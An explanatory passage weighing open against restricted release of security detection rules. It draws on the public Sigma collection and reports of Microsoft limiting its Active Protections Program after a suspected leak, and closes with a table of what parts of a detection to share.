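Anyone who can read a detection rule can look for ways around it. *You Cannot Escape Me* found that attackers could easily evade almost half of a set of widely used rules for company networks. *Exposed Detection Rules*, the outline of a SoCal Linux Expo talk, describes open rules as a potential roadmap for bypassing defences.

But releasing detection rules openly lets many more people test them on their own systems. Users of the public Sigma collection regularly report false alarms that lead its maintainers to adjust the rules. A small firm can also use open rules without joining a scheme or buying a product. Keeping rules secret protects them less than it seems to, since attackers can often buy the same security product and experiment with it in private.

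Restricted release depends on every recipient keeping the information secret. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives approved security companies details of flaws, sometimes including code that demonstrates the attack, so that they can have protections ready on the day Microsoft publishes the fixes. Claims Journal (2025) reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had limited access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak from the programme led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* says several experts suspected a leak, but neither account treats a leak as proven.

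The choice between open and restricted release can differ for each part of a detection:

| What a company could share | Sensible release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an attack method | Open | The attackers already know it, and defenders can adapt it |
| Rule for a flaw that users can repair | Open, soon after the repair | Some users will be slow to install the repair |
| Rule for a flaw with no repair yet | Approved partners | The rule could show attackers where the flaw is |
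| Exact thresholds and time limits | Each firm sets its own | Attackers could stay just inside published limits |
| Names of decoy files and tools | Nobody outside the firm | A decoy is useless once attackers can recognise it |

A company could publish the stolen-credentials rule without its ten-minute limit. The published rule would describe a credential read followed by contact with a new address, and each recipient would choose its own time limit. A thief would then know what defenders look for, but not how long to wait at any particular firm to avoid detection.
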